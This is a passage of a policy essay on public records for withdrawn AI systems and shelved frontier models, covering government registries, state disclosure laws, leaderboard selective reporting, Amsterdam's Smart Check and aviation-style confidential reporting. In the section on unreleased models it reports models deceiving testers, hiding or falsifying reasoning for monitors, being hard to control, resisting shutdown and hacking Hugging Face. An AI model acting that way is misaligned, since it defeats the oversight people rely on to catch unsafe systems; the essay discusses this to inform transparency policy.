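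A provider that cancels a filing, unlike one that makes a withdrawal entry, does not have to add a reason or any results. The authorities also cancel filings when a provider obtained one with false information, or when they have closed its website or revoked its licence for serious violations. So a cancelled filing could mean that a service had too few users, or that the government shut it down.

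In Toner and colleagues' translation, the rules require the regulator to publish filings but not to publish cancellations or keep cancelled filings visible. The regulator therefore decides whether the public can still find an entry after a service ends. A researcher who had saved an earlier list could compare it with the current one to see which services had gone. Providers must also display their filing number on their website or app, but that notice is likely to disappear with the service.

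### The Dutch and UK registries

The Netherlands and the UK both publish records of algorithms that public bodies use. In the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public body can mark an algorithm as out of use and give its start and end dates, so readers can work out how long it was in use. They cannot do this with the US inventory.

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish records of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public. A record can list a tool's phase as "Retired".

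Marking an entry is better than removing it, because people can still read what the tool did and which body used it. Someone who lost a benefit might discover that an algorithm played a part. But neither registry has a dedicated field for why a tool stopped or how it performed, and neither covers private companies. Public bodies may also disagree with outsiders about what needs a record. The UK welfare department described A-cubed as a completed proof of concept, and a department that sees a prototype that way may not think it ever had a tool to register.

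### How the registries compare

The EU database appears in three rows because its rules differ for providers, public deployers and tests.

| Registry | Who must enter, and when | What changes when a system stops | How long the entry stays | Reason or results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal inventory | Most federal agencies, once a year, including projects in development | Agency marks the use as retired | One further inventory, after which the agency may omit it | Neither |
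| EU database, providers | Providers of most high-risk systems, before sale or use | Provider updates the status | No period set | Neither, though a recall has its own status |
| EU database, public deployers | Public authorities, before use | No field for this | No period set | Neither |
| EU database, real-world tests | Providers testing high-risk systems before launch | Provider adds information on suspension or termination | No period set; not public without the provider's consent | No results; no separate field for the reason |
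| China's algorithm filings | Providers of influential online services, within 10 working days of launch | Provider cancels the filing within 20 working days | Rules do not guarantee that it stays visible | Neither |
| Dutch Algorithm Register | Public bodies | Body marks the algorithm as out of use and can add an end date | Can remain, marked as out of use | No dedicated field |
| UK transparency standard | Central government departments, for tools that affect or deal with the public | Department changes the phase to retired | Can remain, marked as retired | No dedicated field |

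## AI models stopped before release

None of these registries would list a general-purpose AI model that a company trained and tested but never released. The leading developers publish a safety report, usually called a system card, with each new model. If a developer releases only the models that pass its tests, its system cards will describe only models that passed.

Suppose a developer trains ten models, finds that four of them deceive their testers, and releases the other six. In its report on each released model, it can truthfully say that it found no deception. A reader of the six reports would conclude that the developer's training methods had worked every time, when they had failed four times in ten. That could mislead a government deciding how far to trust those methods, or another developer planning to copy them.

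### Models that developers have held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes this decision largely to the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, including previously unknown ones in major operating systems and web browsers. The company gave access to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, for defensive work only.

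Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview generally, though its safety policy did not require it to hold the model back and it called the model its best-aligned by nearly every available measure. This was the first time Anthropic had published a system card for a model without making the model generally available. The card describes some problematic actions by early internal versions, which outsiders might never have heard about if Anthropic had not published it.

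The restriction was also temporary. Seven weeks later, Anthropic said that better safeguards would let it offer models of similar ability to all customers within weeks (Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks*, 2026). OpenAI similarly slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By September it planned a broad release, with the strongest cybersecurity capabilities limited at first to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

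In August, Anthropic disclosed another model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release. The disclosure was in one of the risk reports it publishes every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Model 2 seems to be more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic's staff use it heavily for coding and other work. In Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic described it as one of "many different exploratory versions" that it trains and evaluates without intending to release.

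That explanation makes Model 2 sound routine, but *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, attributes the decision to concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity. Anthropic did not give Axios that reason. If readers don't get a clear reason for a decision like this, they will probably supply their own.

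None of these three models counts as abandoned, because Anthropic's staff or partners kept using two of them and OpenAI only delayed the third. A model would count as a withdrawn system if its developer shelved it for good after its own staff had used it.

The most alarming claims about unreleased models come from anonymous sources. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from November, is based on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models reportedly hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believe such models can be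 released safely. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models.

The companies said much less on the record. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, that the company might slow down or hold back, and that it had delayed an early stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson named a shelved model or described a test that one had failed. Their statements are consistent with what the sources said but don't confirm it.

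Outsiders hear about some unreleased models, usually because the models did something spectacular. Mills mentions that an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the help of an unreleased version of Claude, and that unreleased models hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The hack also shows that a model can do harm in the outside world before its developer releases it. A model that did badly in safety tests but did nothing spectacular would probably stay unknown.

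### Which events trigger a report

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is the first of the state laws on the most powerful models. It requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new "frontier model", one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

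The duty to publish a report depends on whether the developer deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party for use. Access mainly for evaluation and use by the developer's own staff don't count. Anthropic's partners were using Mythos Preview to secure real software, so the restricted release was probably a deployment, and the company would have had to publish a report. It seems to have had no such duty for Model 2, which it disclosed under its own policy.

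Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

Legislators had considered making internal use assessments public. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) describes an earlier draft of SB 53 that included a provision for "internal use assessment publication". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the provision's removal among several changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns.

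Developers must also tell the office about a critical safety incident within 15 days. Most incidents on the law's list involve actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. That category excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, so some of what Mills's sources described might not qualify. From 2027 the office will send legislators an annual report with anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed, but the report does not have to cover the internal-use summaries.

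New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same three triggers. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers that fail to file a required document face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

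The next table shows what a large developer would have to disclose about a particular model under either state's law.

| What the developer did with the model | What it must publish | What it must send to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Shelved it after testing, before staff used it | Nothing | Nothing, unless a critical safety incident occurred |
| Let outsiders evaluate it, then shelved it | Nothing | Nothing, unless a critical safety incident occurred |
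| Let staff use it, then shelved it | Nothing | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, and any critical safety incident |
| Let partners or customers use it | Transparency report | Any critical safety incident, and the same summary if staff also used it |

Neither law requires a developer to say that it has shelved a model, or why. The summaries of internal use don't have to list each model separately, so a state official might not notice that one was missing. But both states require large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a developer that promised in its framework to report on shelved models would have to do so until it amended the framework.

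The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary way to comply with part of the AI Act. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, signatories run lighter tests throughout a model's life, including during development, and complete a full risk assessment before they place the model on the market. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that they must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model by then. They report serious incidents to the same office. The code asks them to publish summaries of their model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. A model that a developer shelved during testing would probably leave no public record in Europe either.

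### What selective disclosure did to a leaderboard

The best measurement of selective disclosure by AI developers concerns how much people like a model's answers, not how safe it is. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. LMArena, which runs the site, turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that a few companies could test many variants of a model there in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models.

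Singh and colleagues simulated publishing only the best of ten variants and found that this could raise the published score by about 100 points. They also ran a test on the real leaderboard, where two identical copies of one model scored 17 points apart and two different variants of another scored 38 points apart.

Luck alone could not produce a gain of 100 points. If ten identical variants are each scored with a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 8 points too high on average. With 27 variants, it will be about 10 points too high. To gain 100 points by picking the best of ten, a developer would need variants whose true scores had a standard deviation of about 65 points.

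LMArena's reply relied largely on this distinction. It called the simulation flawed and argued that a company that tests several variants and releases the one people prefer has made a better model, not cheated. It said any advantage from luck was small and would fade as new votes came in. It also said that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024, and that publishing scores for models nobody could use made no sense.

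The reply is fairly convincing about the released model's score, but the unpublished scores would still help anyone judging how reliably a company's methods produce good models. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, so both sides had a stake in the dispute.

LMArena had already promised to tighten its rules that April, after it emerged that the highly ranked Llama 4 variant was not the version Meta had released. After the paper was published, LMArena agreed to change how it chose which models to show voters, but rejected the proposal to publish every private score. California and New York have since passed laws on frontier models, and neither law requires developers to disclose how many variants they tested.

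Choosing among variants could distort safety results more seriously. Suppose a test misses a dangerous model 20% of the time, and a developer keeps retesting after small changes that don't fix the problem. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one of five versions passes would be 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Versions of the same model will tend to get the same result, so the true figure is probably lower. But the system card for the version that passed could look just like one for a model that passed the first time.

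### What disclosure would cost

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything about a shelved model. A detailed account of why a training method failed could save a competitor months of work. Publishing exactly how a model broke into a web browser could help criminals do the same, and thieves could learn that such a model is worth stealing just from an announcement that it exists.

Redaction deals with much of this. Both state laws let developers remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety. Developers must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Anthropic redacted parts of its risk report on Mythos Preview, and asks reviewers inside and outside the company whether the redactions are appropriate. It told the public that it was restricting the model because of its hacking ability, but did not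 publish the means to copy the model's attacks.

It is harder to avoid penalising caution. One developer might test a model thoroughly, find that it resists being shut down, and shelve it, while a competitor skips the test and releases a similar model. If only shelving a model triggers a special report, the careful developer gets the bad headlines. The current state laws have a milder version of this problem, because they require a company to summarise "any assessment" of the risk from internal use, so a company that assesses less has less to report.

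It would help to require every developer to register a model earlier, either when staff begin using it or when its training passes 10^26 operations. A developer that shelved the model would then only have to update its entry. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a research centre at Georgetown University, has suggested moving away from public release as the main safety checkpoint, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026).

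### Confidential filing and published counts

One compromise is to give the full record to a regulator and keep it from the public. This did little for doctors prescribing paroxetine, but it makes more sense for a shelved AI model, which no customer can buy. A regulator could compare failures at several companies and warn others without naming the companies involved. But it would need staff who could understand the reports, and independent researchers couldn't dispute them.

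Disputes over a developer's risk assessment can be useful. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). It concluded that, on the evidence in the original report alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's judgement that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

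An Illinois law of July 2026 is the first in the US to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 2028, auditors can read unredacted versions of published documents under confidentiality terms, according to WSGR Data Advisor. But they will check whether a company follows its own framework, so they may have no reason to ask about a model it shelved.

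Regulators could also publish counts alone. Each year a developer would state how many models it had trained above the threshold, how many it had released, how many only its staff used, and how many it had shelved, with a separate figure for those shelved over safety. Counts give only a range for how dangerous the missing models were, but they reveal very little that a competitor or criminal could use. In the example of the ten models, the counts would still show that the developer had shelved four for safety reasons.

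The counts would mean little without a rule for what counts as one entry. Anthropic's "many different exploratory versions" could be counted as one model or fifty, and Meta's 27 variants might all count as one. It would probably be most useful to count each version that a developer puts through its pre-release safety tests, because those are the results it could select from.

Counts would not stay anonymous for long either. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. If a regulator announced that one of them had shelved a model because it evaded control, journalists would soon ask each company whether the model was theirs. It may be fairer to publish every developer's figures by name, including those of companies that have never shelved anything.

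New York might be able to require an annual count of shelved models without a new law. The RAISE Act allows the state's new AI office to consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency, and such a count seems to qualify.

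## What a mandatory withdrawal record would need, and how it could be evaded

An annual count may be enough for AI models that only a developer's staff used. But when a system has scored job applicants or decided which patients see a doctor first, buyers and the people affected need to know about that particular system. The registries in medicine and AI have failed in several ways that suggest what each entry should contain.

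### What the record would contain

The first entry should be due before the earliest of three events: the start of a funded pilot, the system's first use on real people, or its purchase. With an annual deadline, like that of the US federal inventory, short pilots could end without being recorded. Three triggers also make it harder to argue, as Amazon did, that a tool was never really in use. The definition of a pilot should include any trial in which staff check the system's output on real cases without acting on it, because the first bad results may appear then.

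The registry would give each system a permanent number and never delete its entry. US agencies can drop a system's number and its entry, which makes many systems hard to trace from one year to the next. Organisations should also print the number on letters about decisions the system influenced, so that a rejected applicant could look up the system.

In the first entry, the organisation would name at least one measure of benefit and one of harm, and state how and when it would take each one. Readers could then spot outcome switching. The entry should also have separate fields for intended use and actual use, like the incident report form in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). With those fields, Amazon would have had to record what its recruiters did with the tool's recommendations.

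AI systems usually have no planned end date, so the organisation would confirm every six months that it was still using the system. After stopping, it would have 30 days to update the entry and six months to publish results. The deadline for results would be shorter than for most trials because start-ups close and project managers leave. Harms that take longer to appear, such as refusals overturned on appeal, could go in a later update.

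The record could reasonably use Chappidi and Singh's six categories of reasons for abandonment, as long as organisations could choose more than one. To protect privacy in incident reports, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends categories broad enough that each contains plenty of reports, and advises against narrative text. But broad categories can hide differences that an engineer would want to know about. Chappidi and Singh's category for development problems, for example, covers both a dataset that was too small and a pilot in which few people used the system, so the record also needs a few sentences of free text.

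For each measure, the organisation would report the number of errors and the number of decisions, because a short pilot can produce a high error rate by chance. The entry would also give the name and position of a responsible person at the organisation that used the system, since the supplier may no longer exist.

### When an updated system is still the same one

Engineers change AI systems constantly, so the registry needs a rule for when a changed system becomes a new one. If every new version needed its own entry, a chatbot updated weekly would produce 52 withdrawals a year. If the entry were tied to the product's name, an organisation could escape a bad record by renaming the product.

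Defining a system by the job it does would be more workable. An organisation would keep the same entry for as long as it used the same supplier's AI, or its own, to help make the same decision about the same group of people. Each version would have a dated line in that entry, with its own results and number of decisions. If the supplier, the decision or the group changed, the organisation would close the entry and open a linked one. If two systems merged, it would close both entries and open one linked to both. Switching a system off for more than 90 days would count as withdrawal.

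Under this rule, when HireVue removed facial analysis from its screening product, its customers would have kept their entries open and added a line giving the new version and the reason for the change. Amazon's case is less clear. According to Frimpong, a reduced version of the hiring tool remained in limited use into 2018. If that version still scored applicants, Amazon would have had to keep the entry open. If it did some other job, Amazon would have had to close the entry and open a second one.

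The weakest part of the rule is the phrase "the same decision". A company could describe a system's job as "supporting recruitment" and keep one entry open through ten years of failed tools. It could also divide the job so finely that each entry covered too few decisions to reveal a problem. A standard list of decisions, such as "shortlisting job applicants", would limit both tricks, but somebody would have to keep it up to date.

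Suppliers can also change a model without telling their customers, who would then record two versions as one. Contracts could require notice of changes, though a small clinic may have little power to insist on it. The rule also fits general-purpose chatbots badly, because employees may use one chatbot for dozens of jobs that nobody has listed.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check as a worked example

Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate. In an investigation, officials may ask for bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports requested documents, code and data in January 2023, and the city complied immediately. The city later ran the journalists' tests on real applicants' data and returned the totals, so the journalists could check the results without seeing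 anyone's personal records.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model that used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, such as past benefits and assets, to calculate a risk score. It sent applications that scored above 0.56 for investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications, reject a higher share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It defined bias by the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged.

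That choice of measure mattered a great deal. The next table gives results for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among applicants who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

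The first three measures show bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the last shows bias against Dutch ones. A city that chose its measure after seeing these figures could report bias in whichever direction it preferred.

The city reweighted the training data to correct the model. On the test applications, the new version wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. On live applications in 2023, however, it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Combining the results for the two versions could have partly cancelled out their opposite biases, so an entry should report each version separately. It should also separate test results from live ones, because the second version looked fair in testing but not in live use.

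Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, gives the number of applications and the cost, and describes the politics. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, gives an official account. Together they are enough to fill in most of a withdrawal entry. The last column shows what an outsider could expect to find about a typical withdrawn system.

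| Field | Smart Check | Typical system |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Choosing which welfare applications to investigate | Filled in |
| First entry | Spring 2023, after tests on real applications in May 2022 | Often missing |
| Dates of live use | April or June 2023 to between July and September | Often incomplete |
| Versions | The original, tested only; the reweighted version, used live | Blank |
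| Measures fixed in advance | Number of investigations, share ending in rejection, share of each group wrongly flagged | Blank or vague |
| Number of decisions | Nearly 1,600 applications | Blank |
| Results | More investigations, little or no gain in accuracy, signs of bias | Blank |
| Decision to stop | Alderman Rutger Groot Wassink, November 2023; council agreed the following April | Blank |
| Coded reasons | Ethical concerns, stakeholder feedback, development problems | Blank |
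| Reason in words | The city could not be certain of preventing discrimination | Blank |
| Cost | About €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants | Blank |
| What replaced it | Caseworkers, whose own choices the city had found to be biased | Blank |
| Responsible person | Only a general city email address | Blank |

The row on what replaced the system is easy to overlook, but someone who sees only the reason for withdrawal can't tell whether a system with a high error rate was still better than its replacement. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told the journalists that going back to caseworkers was also a decision, because that process has biases too.

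The sources disagree about the pilot's results and design as well as the dates. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists found that the model led to more investigations, was no better than caseworkers at choosing them, and was biased. Their accounts also conflict with each other. The Pulitzer Center article describes caseworkers reviewing the same applications as the model during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced them. Without a parallel review, nobody could compare the two methods directly.

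The disagreement over bias may partly be about sample size. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six even if the model treated both equally. If the shares were 20% and 24.4%, the gap would arise by chance only about one time in 30. Women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged in both cases, so that figure can't distinguish them, and the entry needs the counts for each group.

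Amsterdam had a public entry for Smart Check, on the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* page. It lists the model as out of use since September 2023 but gives no start date, results or reason for stopping. The city last changed the page in September 2025, but it still includes pre-pilot claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and picks out applications better than staff do. An official in another city who read only this page would probably conclude that Smart Check had worked.

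Journalists can't correct many entries this way. The Dutch register has more than 1,300 algorithms from over 500 organisations, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026). For Smart Check, testing alone took Lighthouse Reports eight months.

### How organisations might respond

A duty to register that starts with a pilot might discourage organisations from running pilots. They could not avoid the duty by going straight to full use, because purchase and first use also trigger it. But some might decide not to try AI at all, and a cautious city might never have tested something like Smart Check. The first entry should therefore take less than an hour to write, and experiments that involve no real cases should be exempt.

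Worse, organisations might keep poor systems running to avoid explaining a withdrawal. The best protection is to require them to report the same results every year for systems still in use. An organisation that stopped a system would then have little more to disclose than its reasons. Researchers would also get error rates for the surviving systems, which they need to calculate survivorship bias. If an organisation kept a system running in name only, the system's annual number of decisions would fall to almost zero, and the registry's staff could ask why.

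Some organisations would describe a withdrawal as an update. Giving each version a separate line in the registry entry would limit what they could gain, because the old version's results would stay there whatever the organisation called the change. This depends on organisations reporting new versions honestly, which a registry could check by comparing a sample of entries with suppliers' release notes and invoices.

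Others would give an empty reason such as "strategic realignment", much as trial sponsors write "business decision". Closed questions would help, such as whether the system had met each measure fixed at entry, whether anyone had complained of harm, and whether staff had recommended stopping it. A regulator can prove a "no" false more easily than it can prove a vague sentence misleading. Organisations would also have to report the results, whatever reason they gave.

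Small deployers can fairly object to the burden of reporting. A dental practice that uses AI to read X-rays has no statistician and may not know how to count the errors. Suppliers could fill in the technical fields and provide usage logs. Exempting small organisations would leave a gap in the evidence. The registry could instead ask all of them for a short entry and choose one in ten at random to report full results. Counting each full report ten times would give, on average, the same estimate as if all of them had reported in full.

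Lawsuits are the hardest problem. If Amsterdam had published the number of women its model wrongly flagged, those women could have used the figures in court. For someone wrongly refused a benefit, providing such evidence is part of the record's purpose. But Frimpong points out that documenting its own failure puts an organisation at a disadvantage to competitors that don't, so a voluntary scheme would attract mainly organisations "with the least to hide". A legal duty on everyone would remove that disadvantage, but organisations would still have a motive to write as little as possible.

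Legislators could prevent courts from treating a company's free-text explanation as an admission of fault, while still letting claimants obtain the system's logs and use the published results. This would probably make the explanations more candid, though a company's lawyers might still advise caution because claimants could use a frank account to work out which logs to request.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

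US aviation goes further and hides who made the report. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975 and soon handed the reports to NASA, because people would speak more freely to a body that could not punish them. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the terms.

A pilot who has strayed from the assigned altitude, for example, sends NASA a report. NASA stamps the time on the strip of the form that has the pilot's name and contact details, returns the strip as a receipt without keeping a copy, and deletes anything else that could identify the people involved. The FAA can't use the report to punish anyone. If it learns of the mistake from another source, it can still find that the pilot broke the rules. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot filed the report within 10 days, the violation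 was inadvertent, and the FAA had found no other violation by the pilot in the previous five years. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

NASA's reporting system received over 106,000 reports in 2023 and more than two million in all, and NASA says nobody has ever breached a reporter's confidentiality. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA does not let the system's analysts also work for the FAA or an airline. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which advised the state on rules for advanced AI, cites the system as a way to encourage reporting.

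The reports are much better for learning about hazards than for counting them. The FAA warns that most of the reports are unverified and that an unknown share of incidents goes unreported, so researchers generally should not use them to estimate trends. A confidential AI reporting scheme would have the same limits, and a rejected job applicant could not use it to find out whether a tool had scored them.

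Anonymity would also be harder to achieve for AI. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, but a report about a welfare model in a large Dutch city that wrongly flagged women would identify Amsterdam. The FAA's waiver is valuable because pilots need their licences, whereas software engineers usually have none to lose and may fear their employer more than a regulator.

Aviation also has specialists who investigate accidents, which confidential reporting leaves out. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that AI incident databases cover many industries and have no comparable investigators. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes Chatzipanagiotis's legal argument that the EU should have independent investigators examine AI incidents and should separate reporting from liability.

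Confidential reports could supplement a public registry. EU aviation law already combines compulsory and voluntary reporting, removes names, and protects people who report honest mistakes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites it as proof that a law can require people to report without punishing those who do. For AI, an organisation could publish dates, coded reasons and results, while its staff sent franker accounts to an independent body. That body could publish lessons from many cases without naming the systems.

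### Harm that outlasts the system

A withdrawal entry that covers only the period of use can make a system look less harmful than it was. Frimpong uses the term "AI debris" for what remains after a shutdown, and sorts it into six kinds:

| Kind of debris | What may remain |
|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Public distrust of the organisation |
| Accountability | Problems that nobody is responsible for fixing |
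| Capability | Staff who can no longer do the work well without the system |
| Data | The system's scores and labels in current records |
| Procedural | Working routines that still assume the system exists |
| Equity | People who still suffer from its past decisions |

Frimpong's best-documented case is the algorithm that the Dutch tax authority used from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Youth-protection services took more than 1,600 children from affected homes. In 2021, the tax authority had still compensated fewer than half of the recognised victims. An error count that ended in 2019 would have missed much of this.

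There is less evidence for some other kinds of debris. Frimpong accepts that nobody has shown whether Amazon's tool affected how its recruiters worked after the company dropped it. Smart Check's live pilot lasted only a few months, so caseworkers are unlikely to have lost skills because of it.

The decommissioning protocol has 13 steps, each with documents that an auditor could request. The organisation first records why it is withdrawing the system, saves the system's outputs and decision logs, and compares its intended use with its actual use. It then reviews incidents and near misses, and checks for each kind of debris. For data, it traces whether the system's labels remain in current records. The organisation must also give people a way to challenge past decisions, name an officer responsible for the remaining risks, carry out repairs, tell the public and keep the lessons for future projects.

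All 13 steps would be too much for most withdrawals. A hospital that drops a tool for summarising meetings has no past decisions to reopen. But three of Frimpong's requirements would fit into any withdrawal entry as short questions: whether the organisation has kept the decision logs, whether any current records still contain the system's outputs, and how people can challenge its past decisions. Organisations that withdraw systems affecting benefits, jobs or medical care could complete the full protocol and add an update a year later.

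Saving the logs is the most urgent of these, because the other checks depend on them. If an organisation deletes the scores when it stops using a system, it may never be able to find the people it wrongly refused. But logs often contain personal data, so the law would need to specify who could see them and when the organisation must delete them.

### Auditing coverage with two lists

A regulator also needs to know how many organisations never made an entry. It can estimate this by comparing the registry with a second, independently compiled list, a method biologists use to count fish in a lake.

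Suppose the registry holds 120 withdrawals. Researchers search press reports and send information requests, and find 60 withdrawals that the law required organisations to register. Of those 60, 40 are in the registry. If the 60 are a fair sample, the registry contains two thirds of all withdrawals, so the total is

120 × 60 / 40 = 180

The registry would be missing 60 withdrawals, a third of the estimated total of 180. The two lists together contain 140 different systems (120 + 60 − 40), so about 40 are on neither. With numbers this small, chance alone could move the estimated total anywhere from roughly 155 to 205.

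The method assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a system more likely to appear on the other. Scandals break this assumption, because journalists write about them and the organisation, knowing that people are watching, makes sure to file its entry. Smart Check is on the Dutch register and in the press, while a dull scheduling tool that a hospital dropped after three months may be on neither list. Scandals therefore make the overlap too large, which makes the estimated total too small.

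The next table shows how large the error could be. In this invented case, organisations withdrew 250 systems, 50 of them after a scandal.

| | Actual withdrawals | In the registry | Found by researchers | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a scandal | 50 | 40 | 40 | 32 |
| Without a scandal | 200 | 80 | 20 | 8 |
| Total | 250 | 120 | 60 | 40 |

The totals for the two lists and their overlap are the same as before, so the formula again gives 180. But the registry holds 48% of the withdrawals, not the 67% that this estimate implies. Calculating the two groups separately gives the right answers, 40 × 40 / 32 = 50 and 80 × 20 / 8 = 200. An auditor may not know which withdrawals followed a scandal, and would then have to group systems by something recorded in both lists, such as whether they made decisions about the public.

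Auditors could build a better second list by choosing organisations at random and checking their software invoices from the past three years for AI products that the organisations had stopped paying for. This would take more work than searching the news and would miss free tools, but it would be as likely to find an unpublicised withdrawal as a publicised one.

Other mistakes push the estimate up. If auditors failed to recognise 10 of the 40 matches because organisations had renamed the systems, they would calculate 120 × 60 / 30 = 240. Giving each system a permanent number to be used in contracts and letters would prevent many of these mistakes. Journalists may also concentrate on organisations they suspect of hiding something, which would make the overlap too small.

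Neither list would include a system that left no trace outside the organisation. Amazon built its hiring tool itself, so auditors would have had no supplier's invoice to find. If Amazon had not registered the tool, they would have needed access to the company's internal records or a tip from someone who worked there.
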